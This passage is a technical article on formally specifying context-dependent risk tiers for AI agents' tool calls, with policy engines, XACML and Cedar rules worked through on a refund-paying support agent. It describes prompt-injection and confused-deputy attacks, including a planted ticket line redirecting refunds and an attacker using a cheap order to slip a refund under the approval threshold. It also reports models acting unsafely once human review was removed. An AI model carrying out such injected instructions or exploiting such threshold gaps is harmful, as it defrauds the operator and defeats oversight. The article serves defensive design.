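# Formally specifying context-dependent risk tiers for the actions of AI agents

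## Agents, policy rules and context

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. It might read a customer's email, look up an order and pay out a refund. A company that deploys an agent usually wants some actions to go ahead unattended, others to wait for a person, and a few never to happen. It can sort actions into risk tiers, which are ordered levels that each determine how the system handles an action. The sorting is hard because the same action can be harmless in one situation and damaging in another. For example, a 150-dollar refund is routine if it goes to the customer who paid, but may be theft if it goes to a stranger. A context-dependent risk tier takes the situation into account. Specifying such tiers formally means writing the sorting rules precisely enough that a program can evaluate them and other programs can search them for mistakes.

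Operating systems, banks and hospitals have used rules of this general kind for decades to decide who may open which record. With agents, much of the information these rules rely on now passes through a language model that also reads text from strangers.

### From text to effects

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to carry out actions such as moving money. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, ordinary code runs the operation, and the result is returned to the conversation. The request, known as a tool call, contains the name of an operation and its arguments, for instance a refund with an order number, an amount and an account. The model then reads the result and produces its next step. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how this cycle repeats until the task is finished.

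Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of this loop as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $f$ is the language model and $p$ is the user's prompt. $Tr_{t-1}$ is the trajectory, the list of earlier actions and the observations they returned, and $M_t$ is memory that persists from one task to the next. The action changes the outside world and returns an observation, which is added to the trajectory and so affects the next action sampled. Whoever wrote a web page that the agent fetched at step 3 therefore has some influence over the tool call at step 4. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, stress that the arguments of a call are model output, conditioned on everything the model has read. The user did not choose them directly,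 and nobody can derive them from the user's identity.

### A check outside the model

Because a tool call is only a request, another program, called the policy engine, can stop it before it takes effect. The engine checks the call against a policy (a set of rules) and returns a decision. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documents a commercial version, in which a gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts every request and checks it against rules written in the policy language Cedar. One sample rule permits a refund call only when the requested amount is below 1,000.

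A developer could also write "never refund more than 1,000 dollars" into the model's instructions. Baig and colleagues object that such an instruction is only text in the model's input, with no more authority than an attacker's text. It can make bad calls rarer, but a busy service handles so many requests that some failures should still be expected even at a low failure rate. A policy engine always gives the same output for the same input, and text in an email cannot change its code. *ConfGuard* (2026), a proposal for agents that plan industrial maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence pattern.

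OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines standard names for the parts of such a system. The policy enforcement point intercepts the request, obtains a decision and enforces it. The policy decision point evaluates the rules. Policy information points supply the attributes, which are named values that a rule can read, such as the owner of a file or the time of day. In a shop's refund system, the gateway would be the enforcement point, the policy engine the decision point, and the payments database one of several information points.

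Standards bodies have begun to fit agents into this scheme. In January 2026, the OpenID Foundation adopted a common interface for authorization requests (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) is a draft for using that interface with the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents find and call tools. It specifies how the enforcement point assembles a decision request from the tool call and the caller's access token. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) presented successor documents in July, which were still drafts.

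"Reference monitor" is an older computer security term for a component that checks every access against a list of what is allowed. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements.

The system must run the policy check on every access. A rule about refunds offers little protection if the agent can also reach the payment system directly from a command line. Tulshibagwale and Olivier warn of another failure, in which no component along the path processes the mapping. The check then never takes place, and the tool runs under whatever other controls exist.

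It must also be tamper-proof. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language and monitor for agents, sets a workable limit: the agent may ask for a tool to run, but it may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals.

Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. A language model with billions of parameters is too large for that, which is a further reason not to let it make the decision. *Agenra* puts the decision in a compact core whose functions have machine-checked proofs.

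### What counts as context

A rule that sees only the name of the tool and its arguments cannot separate the routine refund from the theft. Siu and colleagues define what else bears on the decision as the execution context:

$$C_t = (p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{auth,t}, G)$$

The first three entries are the agent loop's prompt, past actions with their results, and memory. $E_t$ is the state of the environment, such as the contents of the order database. $S_{auth,t}$ is the set of authenticated sources, meaning the users and system processes whose identity the system has currently established. $G$ is a permission graph, with an edge from one source to another wherever the first may access or influence the second. For example, user A has an edge to A's calendar but not to B's.

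Siu and colleagues' main example is an agent that deletes the file with ID 13. In one run, the deletion is part of a cleanup that an authenticated user requested. In another, the same instruction comes from a source with no authority over the task, and the agent destroys data that the user wanted to keep. The tool call is also identical, and only the authenticated sources and the objective behind the prompt differ. A filter on the phrase "delete file" would therefore either block the cleanup or allow the attack. Siu and colleagues conclude that security is a relation between an action and a context, and cannot be determined by inspecting the action alone. They test whether the objective is authorized, whether the action serves it, whether the instructions came from a legitimate source and whether information flows only along permitted edges. This test relies on idealized functions that real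 systems can only approximate.

A policy engine never sees $C_t$ whole. It sees the tool call and a finite list of attributes that somebody chose to extract. If $\alpha$ stands for that extraction and $\pi$ for the policy, the tier of an action is

$$\text{tier} = \pi(a_t, \alpha(C_t))$$

Two contexts that yield the same attribute values get the same tier, even if they differ in other ways. A rule that uses only the file's ID and owner therefore assigns the same tier to the cleanup and the attack. To distinguish them, the rule needs another attribute, perhaps the source of the deletion request, and its value must be correct.

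### A support agent that pays refunds

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with three tools: `read_ticket`, `issue_refund(order, amount, account)` and `send_email(to, body)`. The shop uses four tiers: tier 0 calls run, tier 1 calls run and are logged, tier 2 calls wait for a person's approval, and the engine refuses tier 3 calls. Reading a ticket is tier 0. The shop has no rule yet for emails, whose risk depends largely on their free text.

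For refunds, the amount $x$ in dollars sets a base tier $b(x)$: tier 1 below 200, tier 2 from 200 to 1,000 and tier 3 above that. Paying an account other than the one that paid for the order raises the tier by one, up to the maximum:

$$\text{tier} = \min(3,\; b(x) + d)$$

where $d$ is 1 if the accounts differ and 0 if they match. A refund of 150 dollars to the original account runs and leaves a log entry. The same refund to a different account waits for approval, and 600 dollars to a different account meets a refusal.

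These rules are complete and a few lines of code can evaluate them. Their inputs, however, have quite different authors.

| Value | Role in the rules | Who writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool name | Selects the rule | The agent |
| Amount | Sets the base tier | The agent, often repeating the customer's figure |
| Destination account | One side of the account comparison | The agent, often copying from the ticket |
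| Order number | Selects the payment record to look up | The agent, often copying from the ticket |
| Account that paid for the order | Other side of the comparison | The company's payment system |
| Ticket text, with the reason for the refund | None, though it steers the agent | The customer, or anyone else who can open a ticket |
| Identity of the logged-in customer | None so far | The company's login system |
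| Approval | Releases a tier 2 call | A member of staff, through the company's approval tool |

The agent writes the amount, but as long as the payment tool executes the same number that the engine evaluated, a call for 150 dollars pays 150 dollars. However, the shop may not owe anyone 150 dollars, and no rule checks whether it does.

The order number is a harder case. The paying account comes from the company's own records, but the agent chooses which record the engine consults. Someone who once bought a phone case for 10 dollars can open a ticket about that order and ask for a 190-dollar refund to the card that paid for it. The accounts match and the amount is under 200 dollars, so the call is assigned to tier 1. Comparing the amount with the recorded price would close this gap, but not the general problem that when someone else supplies the lookup key, the engine may retrieve a true value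 that is the wrong one for the decision.

The draft by Tulshibagwale and Olivier shows the same split in its notation. Expressions that begin with `params.arguments` take whatever the caller supplied, while those that begin with `token` take values from an access token whose signature the enforcement point must verify. In one example, a tool for transferring funds, the user's role comes from the token and the destination account from the arguments. A transfer counts as domestic or international depending on the currency argument, so a dollar payment to an account abroad would count as domestic.

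The shop is an easy case in one respect, because `issue_refund` is a structured call with a known meaning and an explicit target. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work at a computer's command line, notes that earlier monitors assume calls of this kind. A line typed into a terminal may read a file, copy it and upload the copy, and the monitor has to identify those actions before it can apply any rule. *Tether* infers abstract actions from the requests that the running command makes to the operating system.

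### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is an attack that places text in material an agent reads so that the agent acts as the attacker wants. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that it will later process. Databases once had a similar weakness, which developers fixed by separating instructions from data. Language models have no such separation, because they predict the next token, or fragment of text, from everything so far. David C therefore expects that the flaw may never be fully fixed. Not every instruction in outside material is an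 attack. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe that says to bake at 350°F, which a cooking agent ought to follow. In the shop, an attack might be a sentence in a ticket saying that refunds now go to a new account number.

In such a case, the attacker gains the agent's authority, a pattern much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so its operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was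 lost.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some users had legitimate reasons to write to its directory. He proposed capabilities, single objects that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it, so that users could hand over only access they already had.

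The support agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because the shop has authorized it to pay refunds and customers tell it what they want. Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" only for cases where an authenticated user lacks permission for a resource and the agent has it, as when an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. Baig and colleagues extend the term to prompt injection. They argue that agents are worse deputies than compilers because an agent isn't guaranteed to use its authority correctly, and because it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Hardy's remedy assumes that the deputy can keep instructions and data apart. If the agent can't, one successful injection can reach everything its credentials cover, which in this case means all of the shop's orders.

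David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this would take `issue_refund` away from the support agent as soon as it read a customer's ticket, since no customer may issue refunds. The agent would be safe but unable to do its job. Risk tiers aim to be more precise by leaving the tool in place and classifying each call by its circumstances.

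The decisions therefore depend on whether the attributes are correct. *Agenra* includes a case in which the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly but a compromised directory returns the wrong address. *Kairos* (2026), another monitor for agents, adds that authorization often depends on where a value came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. It is still unclear whether rules over such attributes can capture an action's risk when an attacker, or the agent itself, can manipulate some of the values.

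## What a risk tier measures

The shop's rules put a 150-dollar refund in tier 1 and a 600-dollar refund in tier 2, but they do not define what the tiers measure. Without a definition, nobody can show that a policy has given a call the wrong tier.

### Levels for calls in context

A risk tier is the value of a function that takes a tool call and its context and returns a level from an ordered set. For the shop,

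$$\rho : A \times \mathcal{C} \to \{0, 1, 2, 3\}, \qquad 0 < 1 < 2 < 3$$

where $A$ is the set of possible tool calls and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of possible contexts. The function $\rho$ stands for the tier the shop would choose if it knew everything relevant. The policy engine can only compute $\pi(a, \alpha(C))$ from the attributes it receives, so a policy is correct if the two values match for every call and context that can arise. They can differ because somebody wrote a bad rule, or because attributes are missing or false.

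*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) defines risk in much the same way for a program that checks agents' tool calls before they run. The program's evaluator takes the session history and the proposed action, then returns one of five risk levels, from none to critical, and a separate verdict such as allow or block.

Risk tiers form an ordered set, so they can be compared. Yang's program, for instance, keeps the higher level when two checks disagree. But the order doesn't show how far apart the tiers are, so tier 2 does not mean twice the risk of tier 1. The shop's rule for unfamiliar accounts treats the step from logging to approval as equal to the step from approval to refusal, although nobody has measured either.

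Some decisions do not fit on the scale. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that intercept agents' actions, describes four categories of action. The system always forbids the first. It normally allows the second, but blocks them if they conflict with what the user asked for. It normally denies the third, but allows them if the request clearly supports them. It should suspend the fourth because the context is too thin or contradictory, as with a change of credentials outside the usual maintenance window. Suspension reflects a lack of knowledge rather than an amount of risk, but the shop would have to put such a call in tier 2, where it would look the same as a call that the shop knows to be fairly risky.

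### Permissions, scores and system-wide levels

A permission determines whether a call may run. The support agent has permission to use `issue_refund`, and most refunds it requests should go through in some form. You can work out from a call's tier whether the engine will refuse it, but knowing only that a call is allowed doesn't show whether it needs a person.

A numerical score carries more information than a tier. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that prices each action and holds a reserve budget, much as an insurer holds capital against claims. A risky action runs only if its price fits within the remaining budget, so a large refund that would go through in the morning may fail in the afternoon. The system also sorts actions into seven classes, from reads to commitments that bind outsiders. Refunds of $5,000 and $50,000 can share a class and still have different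 prices. The cap that separates small payments from large ones doesn't change with the remaining budget, because otherwise an agent with a generous budget could have its large refunds reclassified as small.

Other schemes give one level to a whole system. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* requires the university's staff to classify each AI system as low, moderate or high risk before deployment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the reach of its access and the sensitivity of its data. A single 3 makes the whole agent high risk, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset it. The formula also includes an average with a threshold of 1.5, but it never changes the result, because the average cannot reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2 or more, and a single 2 already makes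 the agent at least medium risk.

Under ARC, the support agent would be high risk because it can execute full transactions. That rating may justify outside validation before launch, but it does not help the policy engine, because it is the same whether the agent is reading a ticket or refunding $5,000.

### The dimensions of risk

Most schemes divide risk into several dimensions. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses six to build test scenarios in which one risk factor changes at a time. Harm intensity is how bad the direct output is, such as the size of a transfer. Scale is the number of people, files or records the action directly affects. Target susceptibility is how sensitive or defenceless the affected party is, and system dependency is how much else relies on what the agent changes. Oversight is the chance to stop the action before it takes effect, and reversibility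 is the chance to restore the earlier state afterwards.

The definitions come with boundary rules so that one fact does not count twice. The existence of a backup counts only toward reversibility. Sending leaked credentials to a thousand people instead of one changes the scale but not the intensity. If an action touches one component and its failure spreads to many others, the spread counts as dependency. Even so, early audits found that the dimensions were sometimes correlated, and Shang and colleagues do not claim that they are statistically independent. A policy that adds up the six scores may therefore overstate some risks.

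Oversight is an awkward input for a tier, because the tier determines whether a person reviews the call. If approval lowered the risk of a 600-dollar refund, the refund would drop to tier 1, lose its approval step and become riskier again. The shop can avoid this circularity by rating each call as if nobody would review it and counting only safeguards that exist at every tier, such as a bank's delay on payouts.

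Some evidence suggests that models handle this dimension badly when left to themselves. Shang and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. In cases where a model had acted safely in the original scenario, removing review before execution made it act unsafely in 45 of 86, while increasing the scale did so in 14 of 78. In one scenario, models that had first withheld customers' personal data sent the same data to outsiders once the user had authorized sharing in advance and then become unavailable.

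None of the six dimensions covers authority, meaning whether the person behind a request is entitled to the result. Shang and colleagues studied accidents in ordinary tasks and left deliberate attacks for later work. Authority is central for the shop because it separates a routine refund from a theft. It also matters because some actions create new powers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) orders actions into twelve classes by how reversible and consequential they are. Reading comes first, and moving funds and making regulatory filings come near the end. The last two classes are changing access rights or infrastructure and creating further agents, because these actions increase what agents can do later.

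*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) uses only four tiers: R0 for reads, R1 for small reversible changes, R2 for changes that outsiders can see or that affect money or privacy, and R3 for actions that are destructive or hard to reverse. The published definitions would give roughly the following results for the shop.

| Call | Main dimension, after Shang and colleagues | Class, after Hsu and colleagues | Tier, after Younesi |
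| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read one ticket | Target susceptibility, if it holds personal data | Read | R0 |
| Refund 150 dollars | Harm intensity | Move funds, irreversible | R2, or R3 if the money is hard to recover |
| Refund 1,500 dollars | Harm intensity, at a higher value | Move funds, irreversible | The same |
| Email one customer | Harm intensity, which depends on the text | External communication, hard to reverse | R2 |
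| Permanently delete a ticket | Reversibility | No class of its own | R3 |

The twelve classes sort actions by kind, so they cannot separate the two refunds. Younesi's tiers depend on both the tool and its arguments. A narrow search is R0, for instance, but a call to the same tool can be R2 or R3 if its arguments broaden its scope. Some of Younesi's examples also depend on information outside the call. Cancelling a meeting and notifying everyone is R3 if an outsider organized the meeting, a fact recorded in the calendar. Younesi describes the tiers as research annotations and claims no formal safety guarantee for them.

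### Calculating risk instead of ranking it

Before language-model agents existed, security researchers tried to compute risk directly. One approach, risk-adaptive access control, weighs the security risk of an access against the operational need for it. *Situational Awareness based Risk-Adapatable Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (Lee, Vanickis et al., 2017) traces the concept to a 2009 proposal by McGraw, who wanted each access decision to use a real-time, probabilistic estimate of risk.

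A detailed attempt had appeared two years earlier. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense on how intelligence agencies share secrets. Fixed rules either kept analysts from information they needed or gave them almost unlimited access. People then made exceptions outside the rules, and nobody could account for the total risk. Cheng and colleagues proposed to calculate it for each access:

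$$\text{risk} = \text{probability of damage} \times \text{value of damage}$$

They divided the resulting scale into bands. Below a "soft boundary" the system allows access, and above a "hard boundary" it denies it. Between the two, it allows access but takes precautions, such as extra auditing or running the program in isolation. An organization can move the boundaries when its tolerance for risk changes. The shop's tiers also divide a single scale into more than two outcomes.

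The harder part was the probability. Under the older rule of multi-level security, people can read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its sensitivity. Fuzzy MLS, as the new model is known, replaces this cut-off with a "temptation index":

$$TI = \frac{a^{\,ol - sl}}{m - ol}$$

Here $sl$ is the reader's clearance level, $ol$ is the document's sensitivity level, $a$ is a constant greater than 1 and $m$ is a number above the highest sensitivity level allowed. The index rises as the document becomes more sensitive or the reader less trusted. An S-shaped curve converts the index into a probability that the reader leaks the document on purpose. The full model adds a probability of accidental disclosure.

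Suppose $a = 10$ and $m = 6$, and a reader with clearance 3 requests a level 4 document worth 10,000 dollars. The index is $10/2 = 5$. If the midpoint of the curve is also 5, the probability of a deliberate leak is 0.5 and the risk is 5,000 dollars. Moving the midpoint to 3, with a steepness of 1, raises the risk to about 8,800 dollars, even though the reader and the document are the same.

Cheng and colleagues say these probabilities are guesses, and argue that every access policy is a guess about future behaviour anyway. They require only that the probability rise with the index. That is enough to rank readers of a single document, but the formula multiplies the probability by a value, so the actual probabilities matter when the values differ. Suppose one access puts 100 dollars at low risk and another puts 10 dollars at high risk. With probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2, the expected losses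 are 5 and 2 dollars. With 0.01 and 0.5, they are 1 and 5 dollars. Both pairs of probabilities rise with the index, but the 100-dollar access is riskier under the first pair and the 10-dollar access is riskier under the second.

The approach brought exceptions inside the system, where an organization could log them and cap their total. Each user had a risk budget, and the system deducted any risk above the soft boundary from it. Managers would reward users who achieved more for the risk they took. This incentive depends on users caring about their evaluations. In the data-analysis system for which IBM built the prototype, programs stayed under strict rules and only human readers could get exceptions. With an agent, the probability also depends on what an attacker writes in the next ticket. Attackers who learn which refunds get through will ask for more of them, so the rate that the shop measured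 last month may not hold.

*Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) considers sensitivity labels that are uncertain and change over time. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that a malicious user may do damage before any precaution takes effect. The shop's tier 1 has this weakness because a log entry does not recover the money.

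*Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) still multiplies likelihood by impact, and someone still has to supply the likelihoods. Its method restricts what a user can do after logging in, in case someone has stolen the session. It finds combinations of restrictions with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and similar data can be satisfied. Because risk and lost functionality have no common scale, the method presents a set of options, each with the least loss of functionality for its level of risk, and an administrator chooses among them. The shop must likewise choose how many honest customers should wait for approval to prevent one theft, because multiplying likelihood by impact does not settle that question.

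### Hard cases

Suppose the shop adds a tool that deletes tickets and keeps a backup for 30 days. The tool's documentation would describe deletion as reversible, so a tier based on the tool alone would be low. But if the backup has expired, or the backup job has been failing for a month, the same call is permanent. The definition covers this case because the context includes the state of the environment. The policy still needs an up-to-date attribute for the backup, and a yes or no may not be enough. A backup that expires in an hour offers little protection if the shop usually takes a week to notice mistakes. A better attribute would be the time left to restore the ticket, which a rule could compare with the time the shop usually takes to notice a mistake.

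An email about new opening hours is harmless when sent to one customer. A mass email that gives ten thousand people the wrong hours causes many of them a little trouble, and nobody can take it back. Younesi's R2 and the external communication class of Hsu and colleagues would each cover both messages. A tier based on the highest-scoring dimension rates the mass email as badly as a leaked password sent to the same list, while a tier based on the average may hide the email's scale. The shop would do better with a table that assigns a tier to each combination of intensity and scale, but somebody has to fill in every cell, and the intensity of free text is a matter of judgment.

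Most schemes put reads in the lowest tier because reads change nothing in the outside world. Hsu and colleagues list the reversibility of reads as not applicable and exclude data leaks through cyber vulnerabilities in a footnote, but they note that sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier. Yang separates reads by their target, so that displaying a project's public description is safe but displaying a file of credentials deserves a warning. A read changes the agent's context. Once the context contains a secret, any later email may include it, and no backup can undo the disclosure. A read can also add an attacker's instructions to the context. The shop's tier 0 for `read_ticket` is therefore reasonable only if the risk assessment of later calls accounts for what the agent has read.

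The same reasoning applies when two calls are safe separately but harmful together. In Errico's example, an agent is allowed to query customer records and to send email, but emailing outside the company straight after reading personal data is a breach. Hsu and colleagues describe a version with several agents, in which one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. No single agent can do all three. Since past actions are part of the context, $\rho$ can give the email a higher tier after the read than before it. The engine must then keep a record of earlier actions, and the rules must define how long a read affects the tiers of later ones.

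### How far people agree

Using the function $\rho$ means assuming that each call in its context has one correct tier. Few studies have measured anything close to whether people would agree on that tier. Shang and colleagues had three people independently label each of 243 model responses. Each response received one kind of label: how clearly the model had recognized the risk, what type of action it took, or whether the action was safe.

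| Label | Responses | Observed agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition of risk, four levels | 82 | 63.8% | 0.512 |
| Type of action, six options | 77 | 78.4% | 0.729 |
| Safe or unsafe | 84 | 88.9% | 0.759 |

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected from guessing, and a common minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. If the observed agreement is the average over pairs of annotators, as it usually is, then 88.9% means that the three annotators split two to one on about 14 of the 84 responses.

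These figures do not apply directly to tiers. The safety label records only whether an action avoids a risk that the scenario's designers had already identified, which is easier to judge than where an unfamiliar call falls on a four-level scale. But the researchers deliberately included responses on which their panel of AI judges had split, so the sample may be harder to judge than everyday traffic.

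Yang's results suggest that some errors in risk level matter much less than others. On 300 scenarios, the program matched the expected verdict 95.0% of the time but the expected risk level only 73.7% of the time. With a slightly larger rule set, about 35 of the 73 mismatches in level were between high and critical. The program usually blocks actions at both levels, so confusing them rarely changes the outcome. However, one author assigned all the labels, so these figures show how well the rules match one person's view. The agreement values in the documentation are what Yang expects from a future study with several annotators.

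Because people disagree about tiers, a formal specification has no independent list of correct tiers to check its rules against. The shop can prove that its rules refuse every refund above 1,000 dollars, but not that 1,000 dollars is the right limit. It can reduce the problem by using no more tiers than it has ways of handling a call, since a boundary that doesn't change how a call is handled only creates disputes. It can also separate facts from judgments. Two employees may disagree about how serious a wrong refund is and still agree on the amount, the account that paid and whether a backup exists. If the rules are based on such facts, the employees can settle their disagreement in a threshold or table that a named person has to approve.

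## Writing risk tiers as rules, and resolving conflicts between them

Once the shop has settled its thresholds, somebody has to write them in a form that the policy engine can evaluate and the person who approved them can read. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) argue against putting access rules in application code, which here would mean the code of `issue_refund`. Rules written there are easy to get wrong, because one dropped "not" can reverse a decision. They are also hard to audit, and changing one means changing the program. A separate policy language keeps the rules in one place, and the program only has to check whether a request is allowed.

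### Attribute-based access control

Policy languages such as XACML and Cedar support attribute-based access control (ABAC). *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC for US federal agencies. A subject asks to perform an operation on an object. The system grants or denies the request based on the subject's attributes, the object's attributes, environment conditions, and policies written in terms of these. In the shop, the subject is the support agent, the operation is a refund, and the object is an order. Environment conditions are facts that belong to neither the subject nor the object, such as the time of day or the current threat level.

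Two older methods are special cases. An access control list uses a single attribute, the subject's identity. Role-based access control uses the subject's role, such as manager or analyst. Roles work badly when a decision depends on several facts. The shop would need one role for refunds below 200 dollars to the original account, another for the same refunds to other accounts, and so on. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion".

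With ABAC, an administrator can write a rule before knowing who it will apply to. In one of the guide's examples, nurse practitioners in a cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse gets access as soon as the hospital records the job and department, without anyone editing the rule. But anyone who can change an attribute can change the decision. Hu and colleagues mention "metaattributes", which describe an attribute's source, freshness or accuracy and can also be used in a decision. They also assume that subjects already have trusted identities. The support agent may well have a trusted identity, but this does not make the amounts and accounts in its tool calls trustworthy.

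### Rules and obligations in XACML

XACML, the OASIS standard that defines the enforcement and decision points, is an ABAC language written in XML. ITU-T's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024) is a more recent version. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) is a draft successor that keeps the main ideas but no longer depends on XML.

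An XACML rule has a target, an optional condition and an effect. The target selects requests by comparing attributes with fixed values, for instance checking that the action is "refund". The condition can be any true-or-false expression, including a comparison between two attributes. The effect is Permit or Deny. A policy groups rules and names a combining algorithm, which determines the result when the rules disagree. A policy set does the same for policies.

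An evaluation has four possible results. A rule returns its effect, Permit or Deny, if its target matches and its condition is true. It returns NotApplicable if the target doesn't match or the condition is false, and Indeterminate if an error prevents the engine from evaluating them. In an example from OASIS, a medical company permits anyone with an email address in its domain to do anything. When a patient with an outside address asks to read a record, the result is NotApplicable because no rule covers outsiders, and the enforcement point then denies access.

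Rules and policies can also include obligations, which are operations that the enforcement point must perform when it carries out the decision. The shop could add an obligation to write a log entry or to get a person's approval before paying. The standard does not define specific obligations, so the policy's writer and the enforcement point's builder have to agree on what each one means. If the enforcement point receives an obligation that it does not understand or cannot carry out, it must deny access. XACML also has "advice", which the enforcement point may ignore, so writing the approval requirement as advice would not guarantee that a person approves the payment.

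### Permit and forbid in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each Cedar policy is a single rule with up to three parts. The effect is `permit` or `forbid`. The scope limits the policy to certain principals (Cedar's word for subjects), actions and resources (its word for objects). Optional conditions, introduced by `when` or `unless`, can test attributes of the principal and resource, as well as a record called `context` that holds other facts about the request.

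If $P$ is the set of permit policies and $F$ the set of forbid policies, Cedar's decision rule for a request $q$ is

$$\text{allow}(q) \iff (\exists\, p \in P : p \text{ matches } q) \;\wedge\; (\nexists\, f \in F : f \text{ matches } q)$$

Cedar denies a request if no policy matches it or if any forbid policy does, no matter how many permit policies also match. The order of the policies makes no difference. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a to-do list application in which one policy permits every user to create a list and another forbids interns from doing so. An intern's request matches both, so Cedar denies it.

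Cedar answers only allow or deny, whereas the shop has four tiers. The gateway can recover the tier by asking more than one question about the same call. For a refund, it first asks whether the call may run unattended. If the answer is no, it asks whether the call may run with a person's approval. The shop can treat these as two actions and write the refund rules as four policies, with amounts in whole dollars:

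```
@id("small-amount")
permit (principal, action == Action::"RefundUnattended", resource)
when { context.amount < 200 };

@id("approval-limit")
permit (principal, action == Action::"RefundWithApproval", resource)
when { context.amount <= 1000 };

@id("other-account")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"RefundUnattended", resource)
when { context.account != resource.paidFrom };

@id("other-account-large")
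forbid (principal, action == Action::"RefundWithApproval", resource)
when { context.amount >= 200 && context.account != resource.paidFrom };
```

The resource is the order, and `paidFrom` is the account that paid for it, as recorded in the payments database. The amount and the destination account come from the tool call.

For a refund of 150 dollars to the original account, the gateway checks with Cedar whether the call may run unattended. `small-amount` matches because 150 is below 200, and `other-account` does not match because the accounts are the same. Cedar allows the call, which puts it in tier 1, so it runs and the gateway logs it.

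If the same 150 dollars were going to a different account, `small-amount` would still match, but `other-account` would match too, and its forbid overrides the permit. The gateway then checks whether the call may run with approval. `approval-limit` matches, and `other-account-large` does not because the amount is below 200 dollars, so Cedar allows the call with approval. The call is therefore in tier 2 and waits for a person to approve it.

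Cedar denies the request to run a 600-dollar refund to a different account unattended, because no permit policy matches and the forbid policy `other-account` does. It also denies the request to run the refund with approval, because `other-account-large` overrides the matching permit, `approval-limit`. The gateway therefore refuses the call as tier 3. All three results agree with the formula $\min(3, b(x)+d)$.

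In general, $n$ tiers need $n-1$ questions. To separate tier 0 from tier 1, the gateway would also check whether a call may run without a log entry. Labeling each policy with a tier, as `@id` gives it a name, would be simpler, but Cedar would not choose between the labels if two policies with different labels matched a call. The labels are annotations, which have no effect on evaluation, according to Cedar's documentation.

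XACML can express the tier in a single response:

| Tier | Cedar: may it run unattended? | Cedar: may it run with approval? | XACML response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Allow | Not asked | Permit, with an obligation to log |
| 2 | Deny | Allow | Permit, with an obligation to get approval first |
| 3 | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The two encodings can fail in different ways. XACML returns a Permit for a tier 2 call, so safety depends on the enforcement point obeying the rule about obligations. An implementation that reads only the decision would pay the refund at once. A Cedar gateway that checks only whether calls may run unattended would refuse every tier 2 call, which would annoy customers but lose no money. However, Cedar's separate checks can contradict each other. If somebody adds a policy that permits a 1,500-dollar refund to run unattended, the gateway would pay it, because it checks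 for that permission first, even though `approval-limit` still doesn't permit the refund with approval. The shop therefore needs to check that every call allowed unattended is also allowed with approval.

### What counts as a conflict

Two rules conflict if a single request can satisfy both and they require different outcomes. For rules with conditions $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ and outcomes $t_1$ and $t_2$, this means that

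$$\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \text{ is satisfiable} \quad \text{and} \quad t_1 \neq t_2$$

`small-amount` and `other-account` conflict in this sense, although Cedar always resolves the conflict the same way. The shop intended this overlap, since the forbid rule is an exception to the permit rule.

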